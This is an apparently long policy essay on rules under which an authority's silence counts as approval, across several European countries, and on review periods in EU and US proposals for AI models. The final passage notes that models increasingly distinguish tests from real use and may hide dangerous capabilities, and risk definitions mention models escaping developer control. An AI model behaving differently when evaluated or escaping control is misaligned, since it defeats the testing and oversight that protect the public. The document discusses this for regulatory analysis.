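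The prime minister's security services handle 22 procedures. In their answer to Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69487*, they described 19 as matters of national defence and public security that could not be approved by silence. Yet permits to transfer cryptographic tools are still approved by silence after four months, and the only explanation given is that this was already the rule. Two courses at institutes for defence and security studies are exempt for reasons of good administration, so an unanswered application to attend one counts as refused, unlike an application to transfer cryptographic tools.

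Ministries also treated similar activities differently. The health ministry planned to let silence count as approval for laboratories applying to test drinking water, where it had previously meant refusal after six months. The ecology ministry listed the approval of laboratories that analyse water and aquatic environments among its higher-law exemptions, with silence meaning refusal after 18 months. It is hard to see why the constitution or European law would forbid silent approval for one kind of laboratory but not the other. More likely, two legal departments worked through their own lists in the same few months and reached different conclusions.

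Scrutiny of these choices focused on the administrative exceptions. Portelli asked the Senate's committee what "good administration" meant and called the term vague. The two senators recommended an audit in each ministry to reduce the exceptions made on that ground in particular. The agriculture ministry had already promised to review its list regularly with a view to shortening it. The government told the deputy Morel-A-L'Huissier that working groups would review the administrative exceptions first. It expected to drop some of them because officials had a year's experience and were adapting how they worked. If an office could give up an exception once it worked faster, the exception had presumably been made because the office was slow.

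## 2015 to 2026: how the rules have worked in France and the rest of the EU

### Faster replies, but no figures

In July 2015, eight months after silence began to count as approval for requests to the French state, Portelli and Sueur gave the reform a broadly positive review. They wrote that replies had become faster because offices now had to answer in time to avoid approving something unwise or even illegal. This is a reason to expect faster replies, but they gave no response times from before or after the change to show that applicants got them.

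The senators did not count silent approvals either, or the unlawful ones among them. They interviewed government officials and a member of the Conseil d'État, but no applicants, businesses or neighbours. The government gave no figures in its replies to deputies in 2015 and 2016, and the French answers to ACA-Europe in 2023 contain none. These official accounts do not show how many permits the French administration has granted by staying silent, how many of those it should have refused, or whether people now wait less.

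To count silent approvals, someone would have to compare the date each file was complete with the date of the reply. A silent approval leaves no document unless the applicant asks for a certificate, and an office that has lost track of a file does not know it has approved the application.

ACA-Europe asked in a questionnaire whether authorities commonly missed their deadlines. The French respondents called this a relative problem, because silence legally counts as a decision once the deadline passes. That is correct, but such a decision can arise without anybody having read the file. In immigration, where the respondents also reported an explosion of requests, four months of silence on a residence permit application means refusal. The applicant can then challenge the refusal, but the office has still not dealt with the application.

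### What applicants had to find out

The senators were more critical of how hard the rule was to use. An applicant had to find the right authority, get an acknowledgement from it, work out whether silence would mean approval or refusal and after how long, and then ask for a certificate. Some authorities sent acknowledgements only when applicants asked for them. Sueur told the Senate's law committee that the publicity for the reform could have led people to believe, in good faith, that silence now meant approval for every decision. Someone who believed this might start work after a silence that legally meant refusal.

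One senator, Pierre-Yves Collombat, described the reform as legislation for advertising purposes and thought it had complicated matters. Another, Philippe Kaltenbach, saw silent approval for a third of procedures as a first step.

The committee also discussed applications that reach the wrong office. That office has to forward them, but Sueur confirmed that there is no penalty if it doesn't. Portelli pointed out that in a commune whose staff cannot tell which authority is responsible, the period for silent approval would never start. Sueur suggested starting it when the first office receives the application, as already happens with silent refusal. This would help applicants, but if a file spent seven weeks in the wrong town hall, the right office would have about a week left to examine it. The suggestion did not become one of the committee's eight proposals:

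1. Speed up the computer systems that let offices share information, so that people need to provide it only once, and fund them permanently.
2. Put more procedures online. In 2015 people completed only about 10 per cent of them electronically.
3. Explain the rule and its exceptions to the public in practical terms.
4. Publish a list of the procedures in which silence still means refusal.
5. Audit the reform in each ministry and reduce the number of exceptions.
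6. Keep consulting local authorities and social security bodies.
7. Make as few exceptions as possible for those bodies.
8. Help elected officials, staff and users to apply the rule.

Most of these would have made the rule easier to understand or widened its scope. None expressly provided for ministries to measure response times or count silent approvals, although an audit could have included both.

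The government agreed that there were too many exceptions. In September 2015 the deputy Morel-A-L'Huissier asked about the proposed audit in *Question écrite n° 88473*. In December the government promised to review the administrative exceptions and to set up a working group with members of parliament to reconsider those created by the statute itself. Two months later another deputy, Tabarot, asked in *Question écrite n° 93360* for exceptions that covered broad categories instead of individual procedures. In September 2016 the government conceded that the exceptions could make the reform look complex, but argued that people could apply it clearly in practice. It did not take up the idea of broader categories.

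By the middle of 2016 the rules had grown to 69 decrees, according to Desprairies in *Le silence positif de l'administration en droit français*, and 59 of them made exceptions or changed the two-month period. An official website added a search engine for procedures under silent approval that June. Desprairies still thought the safest method was to check each request against the legal code and then against every exception, which requires a lawyer, and most people who want a modest permit do not have one.

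In May 2016 several deputies introduced a bill to abolish the exceptions left to the government's discretion and to cap the period before silent approval at four months. On its face, the bill would have extended silent approval to cases such as the isolation of adult prisoners, unless ministries found a reason in higher law to exempt them. The government's power to make discretionary exceptions was still in the code in 2023.

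### Town halls, and the spring of 2020

Before the rule was extended to local authorities in November 2015, mayors applied it only when acting for the state, for instance when they allowed a temporary bar at a village fair. According to Portelli and Sueur, the extension mainly concerned communes, the smallest local authorities, some of which lacked the staff to analyse government circulars.

The government told Tabarot that associations of local authorities had been closely involved in preparing the exceptions, and that the national council that evaluates rules for local authorities had approved the drafts. Even so, two more decrees added local exceptions in May 2016, six months after the rule took effect.

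The pandemic created a different problem for the rule. If a prefecture had received a complete application on 20 January 2020, with the ordinary two-month period, silence would have counted as approval on 20 March, three days after France went into lockdown. The official handling the file might have been ill, or at home without access to it.

According to the French answers to ACA-Europe, an ordinance of 25 March 2020 extended or suspended administrative deadlines that would have expired between 12 March and 23 June, including those from the two weeks before it was issued. Applicants had to wait longer, but an office's closure did not automatically give them a permit.

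In March 2020 many offices clearly could not have answered in time, and the government suspended the deadlines for everyone. An office that is short of staff in an ordinary year may be just as unable to answer, but it gets more time only if the rules for the particular procedure allow an extension.

### What Dutch authorities reported

The Netherlands has better evidence. In *Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb*, a report for the justice ministry's research centre, Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues (2013) evaluated three legal remedies for slow decisions: silent approval, a penalty that the authority pays to the applicant, and an appeal to a court over the missing decision.

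The penalty starts two weeks after the applicant has sent a written notice of default. It rises from €23 to €45 a day and stops after 42 days, at a maximum of €1,442. The results come from a survey of 253 authorities and 16 interviews, which de Graaf, Hoogstra and Marseille (2020), in *Remedies Against Administrative Silence in the Netherlands*, summarise. Authorities said how often each of these things had happened to them:

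| | Never | Occasionally | Often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted a permit by silence | 38% | 53% | 9% |
| Received a notice of default | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Paid a penalty (authorities that had received a notice) | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Faced a court appeal over a missing decision | 70% | 25% | 5% |

For silent permits, "occasionally" meant up to ten times and "often" meant ten or more. If all 253 authorities answered, they had granted at least 360 permits by silence, mostly in environmental and planning law. The true number could be much higher, because the survey did not ask for exact totals. It also cannot show what share of applications these permits made up, or how many of them an examiner would have refused.

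Only 38 per cent of the authorities believed that silent approval had made decisions faster, and 33 per cent believed that the penalty had. These figures are opinions from the authorities that the laws were meant to speed up, not measurements of waiting times. The difference between the two figures is too small to prove much.

The officials who saw an improvement said that they had become more alert to deadlines. They found penalties annoying but manageable, and were much more reluctant to let a permit be granted by silence, especially an unlawful one. This supports the French reformers' idea that fear of an unwanted approval would make officials act.

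According to a letter to the Dutch parliament about the evaluation, published on the government's official publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, silent approval and the penalty both had a fairly strong preventive effect. This is compatible with the 62 per cent who saw no faster decisions, because an authority can prevent a silent approval without finishing its examination any sooner.

According to de Graaf and colleagues, an authority that is about to miss the deadline will ask the applicant to withdraw the application and submit it again. Applicants often agree. No silent approval then arises, and the official record shows two applications, neither of them late, even though the applicant has waited through both periods.

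In an ongoing Dutch study of court cases, one of the three scholars found that authorities had decided only 45 per cent of objections to their decisions within 18 weeks, the usual limit. Silent approval does not apply to objections, but the penalty does, so the penalty had evidently not solved the problem of delay. The three scholars knew of no recent systematic research on how often authorities meet their deadlines in general.

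### Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Germany

All four countries had to transpose the Services Directive's article on silence, but their laws set different defaults. The table draws on their answers to ACA-Europe, Deguergue's account of Italy and the Italian statute discussed below.

| | What silence means | Health, safety and environment | If silence is not approval, the applicant can |
|---|---|---|---|
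| Spain | Approval, after three months if no other period applies | Refusal for activities that may damage the environment | Challenge the silent refusal in court |
| Italy | Approval | The environment and public health are among the exceptions | Take the authority's silence to court |
| Netherlands | Approval for service permits, and elsewhere only if a law provides for it | Exceptions include alcohol licences and, since 2024, environmental and planning permits | Send a notice of default, then claim a penalty or go to court |
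| Germany | Nothing, unless a specific law makes it approval | No general exception, because legislators choose each field | Go to court, usually after three months |

#### Spain

Spanish law comes closest to the French rule. According to the Spanish answers to ACA-Europe, only a statute, EU law or international law can make exceptions, and a statute needs an overriding reason of general interest to make one for access to an activity. A Spanish ministry therefore cannot exempt a procedure by decree for good administration, as a French one can. Spain also uses a single sentence to exempt all activities that may damage the environment, whereas France listed its exceptions one by one. The single sentence is easier to find, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular activity may damage the environment. The Spanish answers also report frequent court cases over whether silence meant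 approval or refusal.

Spanish law also covers surges in applications that may cause an authority to miss its deadlines. The authority must first look for more staff and resources. If those are not enough, it can extend the period by up to its original length. The Services Directive has no such rule.

Even where silent approval is the default, most procedures may be exempt. The Dutch government studied Spain before introducing its own rule, and a December 2008 letter published on Officiële bekendmakingen reported that silent approval appeared to be the dominant system there, but that most permit schemes at the central level were exempt. Spain widened silent approval in 2009, so the exempt share may have changed since. In France, too, the exceptions outnumbered the procedures that followed the rule.

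The Spanish respondents wrote, without giving figures, that authorities generally meet their deadlines to avoid the harmful effects of silence. They also wrote that officials can be disciplined for missing a deadline, so even if decisions are punctual, silent approval may not be the cause.

#### Germany

Where a German law does provide for silent approval, the authority can extend the standard three-month period once if the case is difficult. The application must also be precise enough to make clear what has been approved. In 2017 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that an applicant does not get a permit merely because the authority has breached its general duty to act quickly.

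If German legislators overlook what silence should mean for a dangerous activity, an applicant who gets no reply therefore has no permit and must wait or sue, whereas the same oversight in France would lead to approval.

German legislators chose field by field where silent approval applies, but that did not guarantee that it would exclude hazardous activities. According to the German answers to ACA-Europe, the fields include railways, parts of urban planning, energy regulation, chemical laboratories and the import of infectious material. France's health ministry exempted permits to transport or keep listed micro-organisms from silent approval. The German and French rules may cover different organisms, so Germany has not necessarily accepted a risk that France rejected.

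In German health insurance, protecting patients' health is a reason for silent approval. In 2016 the Federal Social Court held that a treatment counts as approved if a public health insurer does not decide on the patient's request in time. Delay can harm the patient, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. By contrast, mistakenly approving a permit to import a pathogen can harm people other than the applicant.

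The German respondent wrote that there were no reliable numbers on missed deadlines, but had the impression that delays came from staff shortages in some areas and complex law in others.

#### Italy

Italy's rule that silence counts as approval has exceptions. In those cases, applicants can go to court as soon as the deadline has passed, without first warning the authority, according to *Law no. 241 1990* (2011), an English version of the country's administrative procedure act. They can sue for as long as the authority fails to act, up to a year after the deadline. In the Netherlands, applicants normally have to send a warning and wait two weeks before going to court.

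#### Alcohol licences in the Netherlands

The Dutch exception for alcohol licences illustrates what can count as an overriding reason. In a case from March 2022, a restaurant owner claimed to have acquired a licence through silence in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. National law and the town's regulations excluded silent approval for such licences. The town had explained that silent approval could let unsuitable people serve alcohol, and that it needed time to check applicants for links to crime such as drug trafficking.

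The owner argued that the exclusion was not binding because nobody had reported it to the European Commission. According to the Dutch answers to ACA-Europe, the Rotterdam District Court rejected this argument because it did not follow from the Services Directive, so the owner had no permit. The town's explanation is more specific than the single formula in the French decrees.

### Changing a silent approval afterwards

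ACA-Europe's *Seminar in Riga on 27 April 2023* (2023) reports that judges from across Europe found much common ground when they compared their national rules, but that their longest discussion was about two differences. These were how well each country protects people against an authority's silence, and whether an authority may still reach a different decision after its silence has counted as one.

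In Spain, a late written decision can only confirm the approval. If the holder doesn't meet the essential requirements for the permit, the authority can have the permit declared void, but must use a separate procedure and hear the holder first. In Germany, a permit granted by silence is as valid as a written one, and the authority can annul or change it only under the same conditions.

Dutch law gives authorities more power over permits granted by silence. Within six weeks of giving notice of such a permit, an authority may add conditions or revoke it if this is necessary to prevent serious consequences for the public interest. It must compensate the holder for any resulting loss. Standard conditions also apply automatically. For example, if a town always limits the opening hours of café terraces, a terrace permit granted by silence has the same limit.

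These rules address one of Monot-Fouletier's objections to the French system, which is that an authority cannot withdraw a lawful silent approval merely because the project was unwise. A Dutch authority can withdraw one if the consequences are serious enough, and the public pays for the authority's delay. But this power helps only if somebody examines the application within those six weeks, after the authority has failed to do so within the normal period.

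### How silent approval goes wrong

#### Authorities that stop the clock

Some Dutch authorities said in the survey that they refuse an application to be safe if it is about to be silently approved, rather than ask the applicant to resubmit. The applicant then has to file an objection to get the permit. The evaluation did not count these refusals, so it is unclear how often silent approval leads authorities to refuse applications they would otherwise have approved late.

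An authority could defend a request to resubmit because someone will have examined the resulting permit, and de Graaf and colleagues note that applicants often want a real decision too. But an applicant who knows that the authority may otherwise refuse the permit is not entirely free to say no. Dutch law also lets an applicant agree to pause the deadline, so the authority could get more time without a new application. Similarly, French law lets an authority extend its deadline for environmental permits by up to two months if it gives reasons, or for longer if the applicant agrees.

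Requests for missing documents cause less delay under Dutch law than under French law. A request only pauses the Dutch period, so an authority that asks for a document on the last day gains no extra time for its own work. In France, the same request can give an office two more months.

However, de Graaf and colleagues point out that the Dutch rule seems to conflict with the Services Directive, under which the period starts only once the application is complete.

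#### Permits that are hard to prove or finance

A bank may want written proof that a permit was granted by silence. French and German authorities must supply this proof on request, while a Dutch authority must give notice of the permit within two weeks even if nobody asks. If the Dutch authority fails to do so, the permit holder can send it a notice of default, claim a penalty and ask a court to order it to announce the permit.

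The Dutch notice mattered even more for environmental permits while silent approval applied to them, because a permit could not take effect until the authority had given notice and the period for objections had ended. An authority that missed the deadline for deciding could therefore hold up the project by also missing the deadline for giving notice. The applicant might then have to go to court to use the permit, although silent approval was meant to spare applicants a lawsuit.

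An applicant who can prove that they have a silent permit may still lose it. French authorities have four months to withdraw an unlawful one, and Dutch respondents warned that silent permits create false expectations because they are not final. A careful lender might wait until the time for withdrawal and objections has passed, and the applicant would then lose some of the time that the silence had saved. Written permits can also be unlawful, and neighbours can challenge them too, but an obvious flaw is less likely to surface later if an official has checked the application.

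#### Neighbours who learn too late

In the Netherlands, neighbours have six weeks to object to a permit, starting when the authority gives notice of it, so a late notice does not shorten their time. But under the general rules, a permit granted by silence takes effect on the third day after the decision deadline, so building work or noise may start before neighbours hear of the permit. De Graaf and colleagues also mention doubts that an authority that could not decide in time will publish a notice within two weeks. Neighbours who object late because they could not have known about the permit may still have their objections heard.

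According to the German answers to ACA-Europe, the period in which neighbours can challenge a permit granted by silence starts when the permit is granted. The answers contain no mention of an equivalent to France's advance notices.

The former Dutch rule for environmental permits protected neighbours best, because nobody could use a permit until the neighbours had been told and had had time to respond. But it gave up much of the speed for which the Netherlands had introduced silent approval. Neighbours also still had to notice and object if a permit broke the rules, although the law had given the authority the task of checking. If a court annulled the permit, the authority had to decide again, and further silence could not create a second permit.

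### Environmental and energy permits since 2023

The Netherlands has since abandoned silent approval in the field where it had produced the most permits. Under the Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in January 2024, an authority's silence no longer counts as approval of a permit. The Dutch answers to ACA-Europe give several reasons. Many of the activities burden the environment, and approving them by silence may conflict with EU law. Authorities also have to weigh different interests in each case, which they cannot do if permits are granted automatically.

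The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had made similar objections before the rule was introduced, so it is unclear how much practical experience contributed to the change. Applicants can still claim the penalty or go to court. De Graaf and colleagues write that an authority handling a large infrastructure project may decide to take more time and pay the full €1,442. A court order is then a stronger incentive, and usually carries a further penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000.

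Italian courts have distinguished between silence towards an applicant and silence between two authorities. The environment ministry often waited months for the culture ministry's consent to a project that needed an environmental impact assessment. Meanwhile, neither it nor the developer could proceed, and the only remedy was a lawsuit. Mondaq's *The silence of the Ministry of Culture in the EIA procedure* describes how courts have since treated the culture ministry's silence as consent, building on a 2023 ruling by Italy's Council of State on landscape protection.

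For the final permit, however, a regional court in Lazio ruled in May 2024 that the administration must expressly approve or refuse a renewable energy plant within the legal deadline, according to Mondaq's *Italian court decision on renewables*. If it does neither, the developer can sue but does not receive the permit.

One late ministry therefore cannot block a project indefinitely, and an authority still has to take responsibility for the result. This fits the 2001 judgment against Belgium, in which the Court of Justice required authorities to examine every request individually. But if the silent ministry is the only one with experts on historic landscapes, the authority may issue an express decision after an incomplete examination.

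The EU made a similar distinction when it revised its Renewable Energy Directive in 2023. In areas that a state has designated for faster renewable energy projects, an authority's silence counts as approval of an intermediate step. This does not apply if the project needs an environmental impact assessment, or if the state's legal system has no principle of silent approval. The final decision must always be explicit.

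The rules differ for small solar installations. For equipment of up to 100 kilowatts, one month of silence after a complete application grants the permit itself, if the existing grid connection has enough capacity. An inspector can easily find a badly installed solar panel, and removing it is much easier than undoing a wind farm built in the wrong place.

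## 2024 to 2026: what silence means in AI law and in proposals for testing AI models

### Thirty days of silence in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, has its own rule of silent approval for companies that want to test a high-risk AI system on real people or in a real workplace before putting it on the market. Under Article 60, the company sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority "has not provided an answer within 30 days", both the test and the plan count as approved.

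A system is high-risk if the Act lists its purpose, such as ranking job applicants or assessing who can repay a loan, or if it is part of certain regulated products. Article 60 originally covered only the listed purposes. A regulation of 8 July 2026 extended it to systems in products such as toys and lifts, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The sentence on silence is the same in the old and new versions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*.

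That sentence ends with an exception: where national law "does not provide for a tacit approval", the company still needs an actual authorisation. The exception probably applies to countries that have no silent approval for this kind of permit. If it applied only to countries that have no silent approval at all, it would exempt hardly anyone, because Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma found no legal system that relies on silent refusal alone. If the exception does depend on the kind of permit, German companies would have to wait for an answer unless German legislators had passed a specific rule allowing silent approval for these permits. In France, where silent approval is the general rule, 30 days without an answer would be enough unless the government made an exception by decree.

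Suppose that on 1 September a company submits a plan to test software that ranks job applicants. If the authority has not answered by the end of 1 October, the plan is approved. Article 60 does not say whether the 30 days start if the plan is incomplete, and it does not let the authority extend them. The Services Directive deals with both points. Article 60 also requires only an "answer", so a letter asking for more information might be enough to prevent silent approval.

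### Safeguards that apply without an examination

Even if nobody at the authority has opened the plan, the company must meet the other conditions in Article 60:

- The test may last six months. The company can add up to six more by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why, and needs no approval for this.
- Participants must give informed consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data.
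- Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- The company must report serious incidents and deal with the cause immediately. If it can't, it must suspend or end the test.

The authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning, on site or remotely. Springlex's *Article 76* (2024) reproduces the provision that lets authorities make sure tests comply with the Act, including by suspending or ending a test or requiring the company to change it.

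Most of these safeguards take effect only once the test is running. People must consent before it starts, but there is an exception for law enforcement. A company may test police software on people without asking them if asking would make the test impossible. The test must have no negative effect on them, and the company must delete their data afterwards. Article 60 does not exclude such tests from silent approval, so one could begin without the consent of the people affected and without the authority having examined it.

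This resembles the 1995 security camera case, in which France's Constitutional Council refused to let permission depend on how diligently officials worked. If the exception in Article 60 covers individual permits, France could avoid the problem by exempting these tests from silent approval.

The 2026 amendment added separate rules for cars, aircraft and some other products. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, each state decides whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products, and the company and the authority must agree on the plan. Article 60a repeats most of the conditions of Article 60, but it leaves out silent approval and the requirement that the company be able to reverse the system's decisions. Legislators may have left these out because some decisions, such as a car's decision not to brake before hitting someone, can't be reversed, or simply because these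 products already have their own approval authorities. The Act therefore allows silent approval only for tests in which the company can reverse the system's decisions.

The Act also gives authorities three months to tell applicants whether they may join a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Article 58 does not say what happens if an authority misses that deadline, so national law would presumably decide.

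### General-purpose models need no approval

Article 60 covers systems built for a particular high-risk purpose, such as recruitment, so it would not help an authority worried that a new frontier model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities in its own laboratory without asking anyone.

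The developer doesn't need approval to release the model either, even if the Act classes it as a model with systemic risk. Since there is no application, an authority's silence can't count as approval or refusal.

The Act instead requires developers to assess their own models. In the text adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can dispute the classification and does not have to wait for the Commission's reply before releasing the model.

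The Commission can request documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to possible systemic risks, as Osborne Clarke's text shows, but an alert does not take a model off the market.

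If the Commission does not react, the model stays available, as it would if silence counted as approval, but the developer gains no right from that silence. A French authority has only four months to withdraw an unlawful silent approval, whereas the Commission has no approval to withdraw and can still intervene a year later.

### Could a member state require its own licence?

If a member state introduced a licence for AI services, the Services Directive might seem to make silence count as approval. Article 2 does not exclude AI as such, so a paid chatbot is probably a service within the directive's scope. The exclusion for healthcare might cover an AI service that diagnoses patients, and the exclusion for finance might cover one that a bank offers.

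But Article 3 of the Services Directive gives priority to more specific EU laws, and the AI Act already sets common rules for putting AI systems and general-purpose models on the market. According to its first recital, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems, except where the Act expressly allows it. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 also bars states from requiring prior authorisation specifically for online services. A national licence for releasing frontier models would probably fail on these grounds before a court reached the rule on silence.

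A government might instead rely on national security, which the AI Act leaves to member states. If the licence survived and the Services Directive applied to it, Article 9 would require the government to show that a later inspection would come too late. Silence would then count as approval unless the government also justified an exception, most obviously on grounds of public security.

### Three American texts

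In the United States, neither the executive order of June 2026 nor the main bill before Congress provides for silent approval. Published accounts of a draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do not describe such a rule either.

The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October.

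| | Review period before release | When the period ends | Who must act to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | The developer may go ahead | Nobody has this power under the order |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Does not apply | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Does not apply | The Commerce Department, by persuading a federal court |

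### The executive order's 30 days

President Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. According to PBS, he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Some people in the industry had wanted to cut that version's 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The disagreement seems to have been about how much delay companies would accept, so the final figure of 30 days is poor evidence of how long a proper test takes.

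The framework is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). After 30 days, the developer may give the model to its other partners even if government testers have not finished or have found something alarming.

How this works in practice is unclear. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

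A developer may also be reluctant to ignore the testers, because the government has other powers. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic blocked access to them for all users, as the Cato Institute recounts. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that this had abruptly created a de facto licensing regime and that Congress urgently needed to legislate. A developer that wants to avoid such measures might keep waiting for an answer after the 30 days have passed, although the order does not require it to.

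### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it released the model. The report would include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, but no official would have to read it before the release. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department every year. Registration would be closer to a declaration than to a permit, because a developer could operate without waiting for the department to accept it.

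The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months, but the reports would not be tied to releases, so a company could launch a model between two of them. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

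A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing certain things, such as helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If the risk is present or impending, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's release, its further development or the developer's own use of it.

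These orders also have time limits. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary judgment of the risk, it lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order issued on 14 April lapses on 13 July, unless the Secretary renews it after a new finding.

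If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer may release the model. The Secretary cannot then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A short-staffed department could therefore lose its power to stop a model it still considered dangerous. For the developer, the effect is much the same as silent approval, though the bill doesn't call it that.

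The Secretary's silence has different effects on two requests that the developer can make:

- The developer can ask for a hearing on a provisional order within 10 days of receiving it. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. Until the Secretary has decided, no final order is possible, so continued silence lets the provisional order lapse.
- The developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill does not say what happens if there is no answer, but the order stays in force until it lapses or the Secretary lifts it. Here silence works like a temporary refusal.

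A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. The order would remain in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this procedure would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The deadlines would matter more because the government could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

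### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court before it could stop a model. In June the company had called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft would let the government stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

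Private evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft, the report would not stop the model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the court were slow, the model would stay available under Anthropic's draft but be blocked under the FRONTIER Act, at least until the order lapsed.

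The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. One argument for involving a court is that it protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own experience of the administration in mind. But going to court takes time, and the danger must already be imminent to meet the draft's threshold.

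Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft after the criticism. Hashim reports that this part was the wording that would override state laws, and that the company suggested future proposals would address some of the other objections.

### State laws and China

Both bills would override much of what American states have done. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, but not to obtain approval first. Illinois lawmakers added independent audits in SB 315, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its own safety rules, but a late audit does not by itself delay a release.

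China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give the regulator 30 working days to register a complete filing. If documents are missing, the regulator must refuse registration and explain why within the same period. The rules do not say that a filing counts as registered if the regulator misses the deadline. Rules from 2023 apply the same filing procedure to many public generative AI services.

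## What the exceptions suggest for approving AI models with dangerous capabilities

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires every developer of a frontier model to get permission before releasing it. If a legislature introduced such a requirement, with a fixed review period for testing, it would have to decide what happens when testing isn't finished by the deadline. European lawmakers and judges have rejected silent approval where harm would be permanent, where the law required an examination of each case, where an activity endangered people other than the applicant, and where national security was at stake. All four reasons apply to a frontier model with dangerous capabilities, though less clearly than to toxins or explosives.

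### Harm that outlasts the permit

If a developer keeps a model on its own servers and sells access to it, withdrawing the approval can work quickly, because the developer can block all users at once, as Anthropic did after the export controls of June 2026. But users keep what they have already obtained with the model's help, such as instructions for working with a pathogen or patient records stolen from a hospital.

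Withdrawing an approval achieves much less once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. An authority could forbid the developer to distribute more copies, but it could not delete the copies other people already have. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards. France allows four months to withdraw an unlawful approval, but that would be little use if a developer published the weights the morning after the authority's silence became approval, because copies could be in dozens of countries by the evening.

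The two kinds of release could therefore need separate permits, like holding and moving nuclear material in France.

### What an examination can establish

No EU law requires prior authorisation of general-purpose AI models, so the 2001 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities against Belgium would not rule out silent approval for them. The judgment would become relevant if the EU created a permit to ensure that each model was tested before release.

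There is also a practical reason to examine each model. An official who has inspected fifty riding schools has a fair idea of what the next one will be like. But developers find out much of what a new model can do only by testing it after training, so officials can infer little about it from the approval of the previous one.

Tests often leave open whether a model has a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model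 that does so may behave differently in a test, and the testers may miss a dangerous capability.

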